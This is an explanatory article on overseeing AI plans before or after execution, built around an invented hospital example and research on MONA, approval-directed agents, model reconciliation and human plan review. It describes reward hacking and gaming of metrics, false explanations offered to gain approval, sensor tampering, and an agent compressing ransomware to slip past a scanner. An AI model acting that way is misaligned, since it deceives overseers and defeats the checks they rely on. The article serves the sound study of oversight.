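# Judging an AI's plans before execution or judging their predicted or realised effects

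## Three points at which an AI's proposal can be judged

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means checking what an AI system does or proposes to do, and deciding what to allow and what to encourage. This has become harder as AI systems have moved from answering questions to taking actions, such as writing and running software, sending messages, making purchases and drawing up schedules that other people follow. Such a system often begins with a plan, which here means a description of the actions it proposes to take, with any reasons it gives for them. The overseer is the person who judges the plan, with or without help from other AI systems, and the verdict is the overseer's approval, refusal or score.

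An overseer can judge an AI's plan by reading it, by looking at a prediction of its effects, or by waiting to see its actual effects. These judgments can disagree, and AI safety researchers differ over which to rely on for very capable systems. Judging by reading limits the AI to plans the overseer understands, which rules out good plans that the overseer can't follow. Judging by results allows those plans, but it also rewards anything that makes the results look good, and it happens only after any harm is done.

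### What the overseer sees

Before an AI's plan is carried out, the overseer may have only the plan itself, a list of actions and perhaps an argument for them. The overseer has to predict the results from their own understanding of how actions lead to consequences (the overseer's model). A plan that relies on a mechanism outside that model will look odd or pointless, even if it would work well.

The overseer may also have predicted effects to judge, meaning a description of what would happen if the plan went ahead. The predictor can be a human expert, another AI, a simulator, or a learned world model, which is a program that has learned from data how actions change a situation. The overseer can then judge these effects without understanding why the plan would produce them. But the prediction has to be accurate and include the things the overseer cares about. For example, an accurate forecast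 of next year's profit would leave out lawsuits filed the year after.

Once the plan has run, the overseer can judge its realised effects. This requires no forecast, but the overseer rarely observes the effects directly. They usually rely on sales figures, sensor readings, test results or complaints, and a plan can change those without changing the outcomes they are meant to indicate.

In software development, a programmer can often judge an AI's code at all three points, first by reading it, then by running it in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment where mistakes do little damage), and finally by putting it into service and watching for faults.

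### An invented example: the hospital waiting list

The following case and its numbers are invented. A hospital asks an AI to reduce waiting times for treatment, and the AI offers three plans. Plan A gives cancelled appointments to other patients. Plan B is a new timetable for staff, beds and operating theatres that is too complex for anyone at the hospital to understand. Plan C reclassifies some patients so that they are removed from the waiting list. Those patients still need treatment, and they wait longer than before because nobody is keeping track of them.

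| Plan | Overseer's score from reading | Days truly saved per patient | Improvement in recorded waiting time, in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fill cancelled slots | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B: timetable nobody can follow | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| C: reclassify patients | 2 | −6 | 15 |

An overseer who reads the plans picks A, which is a sound choice but leaves the average patient five days worse off than B would. B scores low only because the overseer cannot follow it.

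An overseer who judges by the record picks C. The record is exactly right about A and B, so a hospital that checked its figures while running ordinary plans would find no errors. The record is wrong only about C, which works by moving people off the list, and there the error is 21 days.

Suppose instead that the overseer has a complete and honest prediction of what happens to patients. It gives 4, 9 and −6, so the overseer picks B without needing to understand the timetable, which is a major attraction of judging predicted effects. A prediction of the record alone gives 4, 9 and 15. That forecast is also accurate, but an overseer who trusts it picks C, the worst plan for patients. The one advantage of judging a predicted record over waiting for the real one is that plan C has not yet run. An overseer who wonders where fifteen days could come from can still open the plan, find the reclassification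 and refuse it before any patient has waited longer.

Reading is also less safe than the choice of A suggests. Plan C has a reading score of 2 and plan B has a score of 1, so any pass mark that admits B also admits C. If the AI had offered only those two plans, the reader would have picked C.

### Gate and training signal

So far the verdict has only decided which plan runs, which makes it a gate. It can also be a training signal, which changes the plans the AI will propose in future. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, an essay on how people can check the work of very capable AIs, mentions overseeing actions both to train the AI and to find out whether the actions would have catastrophic consequences. In an example from the discussion below the essay, an AI fixes a bug, tests its code in a sandbox and submits the change. The reviewer has to rate how good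 the change is and also decide whether it is harmful, for instance because it opens a security hole. The rating can be used in training, while the decision about harm determines whether the code is accepted.

A gate is the simpler of the two, but on its own it improves nothing. In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a dialogue about AIs that produce plans on request, an imagined optimist intends to inspect each plan and reject the unfriendly ones. One objection is that the optimist may not be able to tell which plans are unfriendly. Another is that even a reader who never makes a mistake may have to get through a great many plans before reaching a good one. If the hospital's AI produced only variations on plan C, a perfect gate would protect the patients but would not shorten waiting times.

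To change what an AI proposes, developers need training, and the usual method for systems that act is reinforcement learning. An agent (the AI) finds itself in some state of affairs, takes an action, receives a number, the reward, and moves on to a new state. A run of such steps from start to finish is an episode. The agent's policy is its way of choosing an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy so that actions which led to high totals become more likely. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper on a training method meant to be safer, describe the ordinary form of this training. It credits each action with its own reward and with the rewards expected over the rest of the episode:

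r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the action itself, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for the next two steps, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps later adds 8.1 to the action's credit. The agent therefore learns to take actions now that lead to rewards later, which is how reinforcement learning produces something like planning.

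The reward can be a score for the plan as written, a score for its predicted effects, or a measurement taken after the plan is carried out. In each case, it is unlikely to match the designer's wishes exactly. Farquhar and colleagues note that winning is clearly defined in chess and still fairly well defined in the video game StarCraft, though a designer might take for granted some limit on how many actions a player makes per minute. For open-ended work such as conversation or using a computer, nobody knows how to write down a reward that captures everything they want.

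The agent may then engage in reward hacking, which means getting a high reward through behaviour the designer would reject if they understood it. A familiar example is a chatbot that learns from human ratings to tell users what they want to hear. The *MONA* method mainly targets reward hacks that need several steps, none of which achieves anything alone. Reward hacking is different from overfitting, in which a system does well in training but fails to carry its behaviour over to new situations. If an AI learns from the hospital's record to propose plan C, and then proposes it successfully in every other hospital, its learning has carried over perfectly and the fault is in the reward.

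In the invented example, a training signal magnifies such a fault. If the AI at first proposes A, B and C equally often and every proposal is carried out, the average recorded improvement is 9.3 days and the average true saving is 2.3. Training the AI on the record until it proposes only C raises the recorded improvement to 15 days. Anyone watching that figure would conclude that training had gone well, but the true saving falls to −6. If the reward is the reading score instead, training leads the AI to propose only A, and the true saving rises from 2.3 days to 4. But the hospital may then never learn that B would have saved more.

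A check that works well for blocking harmful actions can stop working if it is also used as a training signal. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money by using a computer and starts sending ransomware by email. Its overseers had not foreseen this, but a basic scanner they run on all outgoing code catches it. If the developers then use ordinary reinforcement learning to penalise the agent for triggering the scanner, a capable agent might keep sending ransomware but learn to compress the code so that the scanner no longer recognises it. The case is hypothetical, but it gives a good reason to ask whether an AI has been learning from any check that is used on it.

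A verdict given before execution can serve almost wholly as a training signal, rather than to decide whether a step goes ahead. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* describes such a scheme, which its author learned from Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk. The AI thinks in a sealed-off environment and then proposes a step in the real world. In a small fraction of cases, people pause everything, judge how reasonable the step looks without carrying it out, and use that judgement to train the AI. The rest of the time, a simple script can carry out the step without human review.

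Realised effects, by contrast, can train an AI but cannot gate the plan that produced them. At best, they let the overseer stop the rest of the plan or refuse a similar one later. According to the essay on scalable oversight, a slow gate may leave agents idle, whereas late verdicts make training less effective when the AI is meant to learn as it goes. The second problem would be serious for a hospital that needs six months to see how a timetable has affected its patients.

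### How this differs from process and outcome

Much of the writing on this subject uses the terms process and outcome instead. In a 2022 essay for Ought, which was then building the AI research assistant Elicit, Stuhlmüller and Byun place machine-learning systems on a spectrum between the two. At the process end, people break a task into parts they understand and supervise the reasoning in each part. At the outcome end, training adjusts the whole system together to improve its final results. Stuhlmüller and Byun argue for the process end, chiefly because outcome measures invite gaming and because many important tasks take too long to yield outcomes. Their examples of trust in process come from outside AI. Engineers, for instance, expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes unfold.

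One of Ought's examples, an AI adviser on business decisions, roughly matches the three points of judgement. In the outcome version, the adviser learns from the returns that followed trades, product launches and hiring, so it favours actions that look good in hindsight. In the process version, it imitates actions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who has AI tools for evaluating them thoroughly. In a mixed version, the adviser imitates actions that humans chose in advance, but when several look similarly good, a black-box predictor of long-term metrics (one whose workings nobody can inspect) chooses among them.

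In the hospital example, the mixture's outcome depends on how close the reading scores must be and on what the predictor predicts. If only plans with similar reading scores go to the predictor, plan A wins unopposed because no other plan scores close to its 4. A band wide enough to include B also includes C, which scored higher than B. The predictor then decides between them, and if it predicts the hospital's own waiting-time metric, C wins.

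The adviser also shows one way the two distinctions differ. Predicted effects have no fixed position on Ought's spectrum. A forecast that the supervisor can follow and question belongs to the thorough evaluation at the process end, while the same forecast from a black box moves the system towards the outcome end. On the path from plan to effects, their position is the same whether or not anyone understands the predictor, because the verdict still comes before the plan runs and relies on a prediction of what the plan would do.

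"Process supervision" has come to mean giving an AI a score for each step of its work. Some methods compute these scores from results, so that a step scores well if attempts that pass through it tend to end well. Such scores are judgements of effects, though they are easily mistaken for judgements of the steps themselves. In a blog post explaining *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah rule them out of their method, in which approval has to reflect how good an action seems for the future "without checking what actually happens". In the discussion below the post, one of the paper's authors adds that whether training passes rewards back to earlier actions is a partly independent choice. Developers can score every step on its merits and still credit an early step for the high scores of later ones.

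The deepest difference concerns the plan itself, which comes before its effects but is also an outcome of the thinking that produced it. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* objects to the word "process" for this reason. Someone who looks only at the steps an AI prints out sees an orderly procedure, but each step is the product of computation that nobody has seen. In Karnofsky's version, the AI may think for five hours out of view and then propose sending an email. The proposal still counts as supervised by process, provided that the AI had no contact with the outside world in those hours. Ought's version also appears to require limits on how much hidden computation goes into each step. The overseer who reads plan B judges it before it has any effects, without knowing how the AI arrived at it.

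For that reason some evaluators consider the AI that produced the plan. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it, meaning the AI and the way its developers created it. He observes that most real evaluation mixes the two. The hospital could likewise consider the AI's record. If the AI had produced many simpler timetables that the staff could check, and all of them had proved sound, the overseer would have some reason to try plan B without being able to follow it. The strength of that reason would depend on whether an AI that is reliable on timetables people can check is also reliable on one they cannot.

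## Judging the plan: how the overseer's own understanding sets the limit

An overseer who judges a plan by reading it predicts what the proposed actions would cause, then decides how good that result would be. Even an overseer who is careful, honest and sure of what they want will give the wrong verdict if they misunderstand what the actions would cause.

### The score and its two errors

Let a stand for a plan, s for a possible result, and V(s) for how good the overseer considers that result. The overseer's model gives each result a probability of following from the plan, P_H(s | a). The overseer's score is the average value of the possible results, counting each in proportion to that probability:

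S(a) = Σ P_H(s | a) × V(s)

The sign Σ means adding up over all possible results. The plan's true expected value uses the real probabilities, P(s | a), instead:

T(a) = Σ P(s | a) × V(s)

Both lines contain the same V, so any gap between S and T comes from wrong beliefs about consequences, not wrong values. Real overseers can also misjudge how much they would like a result once it arrived.

The reading scores in the hospital example could arise as follows. Suppose the manager gives timetable B a 55% chance of working, which would save 10 days per patient, and a 45% chance of causing confusion, which would add 10 days. The score is 5.5 − 4.5 = 1. If the real chance of success is 95%, the plan is worth 9.5 − 0.5 = 9. For plan C, suppose the manager gives an 80% chance that the reclassified patients no longer need treatment, which would save everyone else 4 days, and a 20% chance that they do,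 which would be worth −6. The score is 3.2 − 1.2 = 2. In fact all of them still need treatment, so the true value is −6.

With a pass mark of 2, the manager makes both possible errors, refusing a good plan that nobody can follow and passing a bad plan whose harm nobody has noticed. The first error is easier to correct. The hospital can reconsider a timetable it has refused, but patients who have waited longer because of a bad one cannot get that time back. A cautious manager might therefore refuse anything they don't understand. This rule blocks B, which is obviously baffling, but not C, which reads like routine paperwork and which the manager wrongly believes they understand.

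If the score is never wrong by more than some amount ε for any plan on offer, the plan with the highest score is guaranteed to be at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the overseer may overrate the chosen plan by up to ε and underrate the best plan by up to ε. In the hospital example, ε is 8 days, so the loss could be at most 16 days, and the actual loss from choosing plan A is 5. Since ε has to cover the plan the overseer misjudges most badly, good judgement on typical plans is not enough, especially if training has selected the AI for plans that score well.

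### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed building AI systems around this kind of judgement in 2014. An approval-directed agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each action if the overseer thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano contrasted it with a goal-directed agent, which takes whatever action it expects to bring about some outcome.

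The main attraction is that the overseer has less to judge. To give a goal-directed AI a safe goal, people would need to say which outcomes are good, and for a very capable AI those outcomes could include the whole future. An overseer who rates actions only has to compare the available next steps. The overseer can also start with a weak AI and get stronger help as the AI improves.

In exchange, performance is limited by whichever of the AI and the overseer has the weaker judgment. An action has to look good to both, so an approval-directed chess program would play the moves its overseer thinks are good and might pass over better ones. Christiano accepted this limit partly because he expected the failures to be mild. If an overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent does careless work, whereas a goal-directed AI with a slightly wrong goal might pursue it vigorously and hide the problem.

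The ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. Christiano gives the example of an AI deciding whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing. The AI believes that its overseer knows whether the bridge will hold. If the overseer always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the AI crosses. Suppose the overseer instead gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0 to a collapse and 0.995 to a detour, because a detour wastes only a little time. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, so the AI takes the detour.

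In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano turned the idea into a procedure that programmers could write with existing tools. It uses two learning systems, a proposer and a challenger, and runs as follows:

1. The proposer suggests an action. In 99% of cases the system simply takes it.
2. In the other 1%, the challenger can object. If it does not, the system takes the action and the challenger scores 0.
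3. If the challenger objects, a human operator reviews the action.
4. The operator can call on further AI assistants, which follow the same procedure except that a challenger has the chance to object to everything they do.
5. The operator gives the proposer +1 or −1 for the quality of the proposal, and gives the challenger +1 or −1 for whether the objection was appropriate.
6. The system drops the action and the proposer suggests another.

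Out of 10,000 actions, about 100 reach the challenger, and the operator sees only those the challenger objects to. Because 99% of actions run without any review, most of the safety has to come from training. Training uses only the cases that receive a score, so the proposer learns to act as if every action will be scored.

The challenger's scores also affect which actions the operator sees. If the challenger thinks the operator will find an objection appropriate with probability p, objecting has an expected score of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is better than the 0 for silence only when p is above one half. An operator who counts objections as appropriate only when the action turns out to be bad would rarely hear about a 30% risk of serious harm. To hear about such risks, the operator has to reward objections that were worth raising even if the action turned out fine.

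Christiano sets a demanding target for approval-directed agents. If developers could automate a task at some cost, the agent should be able to do it for not much more, and in a way the operator is happy with. Success depends on two hopes, which he calls explicability and efficacy, and on the AI being unable to win approval by undermining the review.

Explicability means that AI systems are nearly as good at explaining their choices as at making them, and that their explanations are rigorous enough to distinguish correct actions from incorrect ones. For training, an AI must be able to learn to act well from feedback on its explanations alone. Efficacy means that an operator with AI assistants can judge a proposal as if the operator were as intelligent as the assistants. The operator and assistants would have to learn to do this without any outside signal of whether their judgements were right.

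Both hopes are trivial where the operator can let the AI do the task and see how it went. They matter where people can't tell whether the AI has succeeded, where results take a very long time to appear, or where a trial would give the AI a chance to interfere with the evaluation.

Christiano himself gave an example where explicability is hard to achieve. Developers can train an AI to fly a drone by rewarding good flying, but it is much harder to build one that can explain why a particular motor command suits a particular moment. He expected his agent to fall short of the best existing systems in most fields. People can manage without the explanation for a drone because they can see it fly, but the same difficulty would matter more for an AI that drew up economic policy.

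Everyday experience supports efficacy. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, observes in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that a bug is much easier to confirm than to find. A programmer who is told which input triggers the fault and which line goes wrong can check both. An assistant could help the hospital manager with plan C in the same way, by naming three reclassified patients who still need operations. Plan B is harder to help with, because the manager has no positive reason to trust the timetable, and an assistant that searches for faults and finds none gives only indirect evidence for it.

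### A plan that makes sense only to the AI

Subbarao Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University has worked out what an explanation must do for a plan to make sense to the person judging it. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) uses a standard formal description of planning, in which a model consists of a starting situation, a goal and a list of actions. Each action has a cost, conditions that must hold before anyone can take it, and effects. A plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs, or infinity if the plan fails to reach the goal. The optimal plan is the one with the lowest cost.

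The AI has one model of the task, M_R, and the human has another, M_H. The AI's plan π\* is optimal in its own model but puzzles the human when

C(π\*, M_R) = C\*(M_R) and C(π\*, M_H) > C\*(M_H)

Here C(π\*, M) is the cost of the plan in model M, and C\*(M) is the cost of the best plan in that model.

Their example is Fetch, a warehouse-style robot that may topple over unless it tucks in its arm and lowers its body before it moves. Someone asks it to carry a block to another place, so it picks up the block, tucks its arm, moves and puts the block down. The human doesn't know about the balance problem, so tucking the arm looks like a wasted step. If every action costs 1, the two models compare as follows.

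| Plan | Cost in the robot's model | Cost in the human's model |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up, tuck arm, move, put down | 4 | 4 |
| Pick up, move, put down | Infinite: the robot can't move safely | 3 |

In this theory, an explanation is a set of corrections to the human's model that makes the AI's plan optimal in that model too. Chakraborti and colleagues call this process model reconciliation. Fetch needs to explain only that it must have its arm tucked to move. The short plan then fails in the human's model as well, and the four-step plan becomes optimal.

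The human still doesn't know why the arm matters, and the explanation can stop working as they learn more. Suppose they later find out that the robot must also crouch before it moves, but not that tucking the arm makes it crouch. The plan now seems to lack a step. A sturdier explanation says from the start that the robot must crouch to move and that tucking the arm makes it crouch. The plan will then still look optimal to the human, whatever else they learn about the robot.

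Good explanations can be short but take a long time to find. In one set of simulated puzzles with blocks, the two models differed in ten places, and two or three corrections were enough to explain the plan. The search for the smallest explanation slowed sharply as the number of differences grew. For one puzzle, it took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten. An AI that finds a good plan quickly may therefore need much longer to find a short explanation for it.

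The AI can avoid explaining its plan by choosing one that already makes sense to the human. Planning researchers call such a plan "explicable", meaning that it needs no explanation, which is almost the opposite of Christiano's usage. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) measured the downside of this choice in a follow-up study with the same main title. In their mock rescue, a robot was inside a damaged building and a commander outside had a map from before the disaster. Rubble had since closed some routes, and others had opened up.

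The robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections to the commander's map. Compromise plans had an average cost of 8.5 and needed one correction. Plans that were already optimal on the old map needed no corrections, but their average cost was 16. A commander who accepted only routes that the old map supported would therefore have ended up with almost three times the cost of the best plans, a direct measure of what an overseer loses by approving only what their present model justifies. The ratio is rough because the averages come from unequal groups of 124, 25 and 40 cases.

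Twenty-seven people took the commander's role, and after an explanation they usually judged the plan correctly. However, every plan in the study could be carried out and every explanation was true, so nobody had to catch a false one. Participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time when a plan was already the best one on their own map, which is less encouraging for the theory. The scoring rewarded caution, and people can't easily work out which route is best.

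The 2017 theory leaves this difficulty out, because it assumes that the human can compute the best plan in a given model as well as the AI can. In practice, an overseer may lack a fact, such as the robot's tendency to topple, or may have all the facts and be unable to work out what follows from them. The hospital's staff might know everything about their beds, shifts and operating theatres and still be unable to see that timetable B would work. Correcting their beliefs would not help, because none of them are wrong.

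The early theory also assumes that the AI knows the human's model, which is seldom true when the overseer is a real person. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) replaces this assumption with a dialogue. The AI offers an explanation, the human evaluates it, and the AI uses the evaluation to learn what the human believes before it tries again. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on the subject, still defines an explanation as a change to the person's mental model that makes the AI's optimal plan optimal in that model too.

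That definition poses a serious risk for oversight, because a false change to the overseer's model can satisfy it as well as a true one. Chakraborti and colleagues allow only corrections that agree with the AI's own model, and note that an AI without this restriction could give explanations it knows to be false. If the AI told the hospital manager that every reclassified patient had already had treatment elsewhere, plan C would look excellent. An overseer who accepts explanations can approve better plans, but Christiano's efficacy requires the overseer to be able to tell whether the explanations are true.

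### Breaking a plan into parts people can check

People who have the facts but can't follow a whole plan may still be able to follow its parts. Ought's case for supervising process relies on this. For example, to find out whether iron supplements would help someone, an AI could clarify the question, search for papers, check whether each one is relevant and well designed, discard the weak ones and summarise the rest. A person can check each of these steps without knowing the answer.

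For timetable B, this would mean checking that no nurse works two shifts in a row, that no theatre has two bookings at once and that every patient has a slot. These checks rule out many ways the timetable could fail. If they raised the manager's estimate of its chance of success from 55% to 75%, the score would rise from 1 to 5, enough to beat plan A. But the manager would still not understand where the nine-day saving came from. It might depend on how thousands of bookings fit together, in which case looking at any single booking would not explain it.

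Part of Ought's argument concerns tasks where outcomes aren't available, such as forecasting decades ahead, making policy, or AI safety research. Training on outcomes works best where results arrive quickly, as they do when an AI tries to keep people watching videos or to persuade someone in a short conversation. Ought worries that AI will become very good at fast tasks like these while remaining poor at the slow ones that people need to manage AI well. If people can judge the steps of a long forecast, they can train an AI to make one without waiting thirty years for the outcome.

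Ought also argues that rewarding results invites gaming. Developers can't write a reward that captures everything people want, so they reward results that seem good. As AI systems become more capable, more effort goes into raising that measure, and Ought expects that systems will eventually compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution if that is the easiest way to raise it. If people choose the parts of a system for good reasons, the AI has no overall measure to game. This protection is only as strong as people's judgement of those reasons, and an AI that learns from their judgements may learn to please them.

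Ought concedes that, on any single measure, a system trained end to end, with all its parts adjusted together for the final result, would nearly always beat one whose parts people supervise separately. An end-to-end system might begin with sensible parts, but they lose their separate meanings as training adjusts them for the overall score, and people can no longer check them one at a time. Early systems for image recognition and language processing had more human-designed structure, and end-to-end systems replaced them because they worked much better.

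This concession matters most where results are easy to measure. A hospital gets a new waiting-time figure every week, and its managers would be under constant pressure to train on it. A forecast thirty years ahead has no timely result to train on, so the end-to-end approach has little to offer there. Ought hopes that advanced process-based systems could resist the pressure to train on results by rejecting changes that would make their parts unintelligible. It admits that this hope is fragile and depends on a fairly clear line between parts that have a role of their own and parts that don't.

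### Can people check a far more capable planner?

Explanations, assistants and checks on separate parts all extend what an overseer can judge. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that they can't extend it far enough for the plans that would matter most. His 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* lists reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level.

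The argument is that an AI more capable than people in some field considers options they would never think of, so they can't go through all the possibilities. Its output then acts on a world that people only partly understand, so they can't tell by inspecting the output whether the consequences will be good. Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with what he calls a pivotal act, a single step large enough to save the world from dangerous AI. If people don't already know how to take such a step, the AI's plan for it must use something they don't know. In that case, he concludes, they can't work out all of the plan's results from their own knowledge.

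He illustrates the point with an air conditioner. People in the thirteenth century who were shown its correct design would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws they had not discovered. In the formula above, P_H would assign almost no probability to the actual result.

The example is a strong argument against judging a design alone, but a weaker one against judging a design together with an explanation. A patient teacher could show a medieval reader that gases cool as they expand, and build up from there. This would amount to a very long model reconciliation, with experiments so that the reader didn't have to take the physics on trust. The reader could also switch the machine on and feel the cold air, but that is a reasonable way to check a plan only if a bad one would do little damage.

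Christiano's June 2022 reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, calls the claim that people could not verify such plans "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". His main reason is experience in research and development, where he finds checking a solution much easier than producing one in almost every field. He also rejects the idea of a pivotal act, arguing that AI systems could reduce the danger through many contributions, such as advancing alignment research or demonstrating the risks convincingly, none of which would have to be decisive. He expects AI to improve gradually, with systems that can find problems in other systems' proposals arriving well before systems that could overpower humanity.

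The two sides can agree that checking is easier than producing and still disagree about safety. Suppose checking a plan takes a hundredth of the work of devising it. A plan that would take experts ten years to devise then takes about five weeks to check, but one that would take them ten thousand years takes a century to check. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a later post by another participant in the debate, identifies this as the main point of difference. Its author's best guess is that Christiano thinks checking is generally easy, not just easier than producing.

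People in research and development also often do more than read the work they are judging. Programmers run the software they are reviewing, and engineers test a new chip before they rely on it. When these checks are easy, it is partly because people can observe effects, so they are weaker evidence that people can judge an untried plan on paper. Mistakes in purely written work can go unnoticed for a long time. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before one of them found the flaw, even though Kempe was not trying to deceive anybody.

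Yudkowsky's conclusion follows only if the plans worth having depend on knowledge that the overseer can't acquire, even with explanations and AI assistance, and if the AI might be trying to deceive the overseer. People often rely on surgeons and engineers whose work they can't fully check, which is reasonable because those experts are seldom trying to harm them. The MIRI essay points out that nobody could guarantee the results of plans from an equally intelligent human who was trying to fool them.

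Christiano's position requires that people can still check the plans as they improve. To do so, people need trustworthy assistants that improve about as fast as the AI making the plans. His expectation of gradual progress matters because, after a sudden jump in capability, the most advanced assistants that people had reason to trust might be too weak to help. His position also requires that useful work come in pieces that people can judge without foreseeing its every effect on the world.

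Christiano does not claim that every plan would pass this test. In a footnote to the reply, he accepts that an AI might tamper with sensors by exploiting facts so unfamiliar that people could study the proposed actions for a very long time without recognising the tampering. He adds that some bad actions may have no recognisable consequences for many years, by which time the world may be too complex for people to judge whether those consequences are good.

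## How well people judge plans, alone and with help

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about plans from AI systems far more capable than people. Researchers can measure how well people judge more ordinary plans by collecting verdicts, carrying out the plans, and comparing the verdicts with the results. They have to carry out the rejected plans too, because an overseer who runs only approved plans may discover that some were bad but can't find out whether any of the rejected ones were good.

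### Research ideas before and after execution

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, ran such an experiment on ideas for new ways to prompt language models. The ideas came from human researchers and from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In an earlier study, experts had rated the AI's ideas higher after reading them. For the new study, 43 researchers named the topics they preferred, and each received one idea at random, without knowing its source. Nineteen of the ideas were from humans and 24 from the AI. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their idea and wrote a short paper on the results. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know the source of the ideas, scored the finished projects from 1 to 10 on nearly the same form as in the earlier study.

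| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI's ideas scored between one and two points lower on every measure after execution, while the human ideas dropped only on the overall score. The difference between the two drops is statistically significant on all four measures. The AI's ideas scored higher than the human ideas before execution and lower afterwards, but with only 43 ideas, the gap after execution could be due to chance.

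The experts who read the ideas therefore overrated the AI's. Si and colleagues also found little sign that the experts' scores put the ideas in the right order. An overseer who knew that AI ideas turn out two points worse could subtract two points from each score, but this would not correct the order. The correlation between expected and measured effectiveness was 0.17 among the AI's ideas and 0.02 among the human ideas, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. These correlations are rough, because with 24 ideas a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54. The expected and measured scores also came from separate rounds of review, and differences in taste between reviewers would weaken the correlation.

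This is partly because people who read an untested idea often judged it as if it would work. One reviewer wrote that an AI idea would deserve a place at any conference, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". This reviewer rated V, the value of a good result in the formula for the overseer's score, but left out P_H, the probability of getting one.

After the experiments, reviewers could see whether the method worked. They also noticed faults that were already in the plan, such as missing comparisons with older methods and heavy computing requirements. One AI idea relied on a dataset that did not exist, which anyone could have discovered before execution by looking for it.

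The researchers who carried out the ideas changed about three experimental details in each. In six of the AI's ideas, they replaced planned human ratings with a cheaper automatic evaluation, which made the projects less impressive. Leaving out those six did not close the gap. The later scores also depend on how well the researchers carried out each idea, but reviewers rated the two groups about equally on code quality and faithfulness to the original idea.

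The AI ideas came from a 2024 model and concerned only prompting, so the study is a poor guide to the ideas of current systems. Its finding about the reviewers will probably stay relevant for longer. They were experts reading proposals in their own field, but their scores still did little to predict which proposals would succeed. Judging the proposals by their results, however, meant carrying them out, which took about 4,400 hours of work for the 43 projects. Each review of a finished project took less than an hour.

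People outside AI research also find it hard to forecast which plans will work. *Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science* (Milkman and colleagues, 2021) tested 54 four-week programmes that encouraged exercise on about 61,000 members of an American gym chain. Forty-five per cent of the programmes increased weekly gym visits, by 9% to 27%. Forecasters with no stake in the programmes failed to predict which would work best. The most successful one offered small rewards for coming back after a missed workout. That plan is easy to understand, so an overseer can follow every step of a plan and still not know how people will respond to it.

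### Approving an agent's plan

Overseers of AI agents more often judge small plans for routine tasks. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, asked 248 people to work through six such tasks with an AI assistant. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old language model, and acted only in a simulation. For each task it wrote a plan in numbered steps, and participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers chose three tasks with a correct plan and three with a flawed one. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, correct the assistant while it carried out the plan, do both, or do neither. The results for the 63 people who could do neither were as follows.

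| Task | Researchers' rating of the plan (1–5) | Participants who trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

Among all the participants who could not edit plans, about 87% trusted the flawed plans, and about the same share trusted the correct ones. Their approval of a plan was therefore no evidence that it was sound.

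The currency plan shows how easily a reader can miss a flaw. The user wanted two transactions, and the plan put both in one step. The assistant could take only one action per step, so it left one out. A tutorial had explained this rule to the participants, but the step still looks complete because it mentions both transactions.

He and colleagues counted trust as misplaced whenever a plan's rating was below 5, which is harsh on people who trusted the credit card plan, since it was rated below 5 but usually worked. The plan for Japan received the top rating but nearly always failed, because the assistant picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Participants look little better if their trust is judged by outcomes instead. Of the participants, 94% and 87% trusted the two plans that almost always worked, and 89% and 81% trusted the two that almost never worked.

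Letting people edit the plans did not reliably improve them. Editing raised the average rating of the currency plan from 2.0 to about 2.3 but lowered the ratings of all three correct plans by 0.2 to 0.7 points. Stepping in during execution was more useful for the trip to Japan, where it raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23%. At that stage, participants had an itinerary they could compare with the request.

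The participants worked on invented errands for an hourly wage, with a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. People might read more carefully if the assistant were about to spend their own money.

### What approval rates can show

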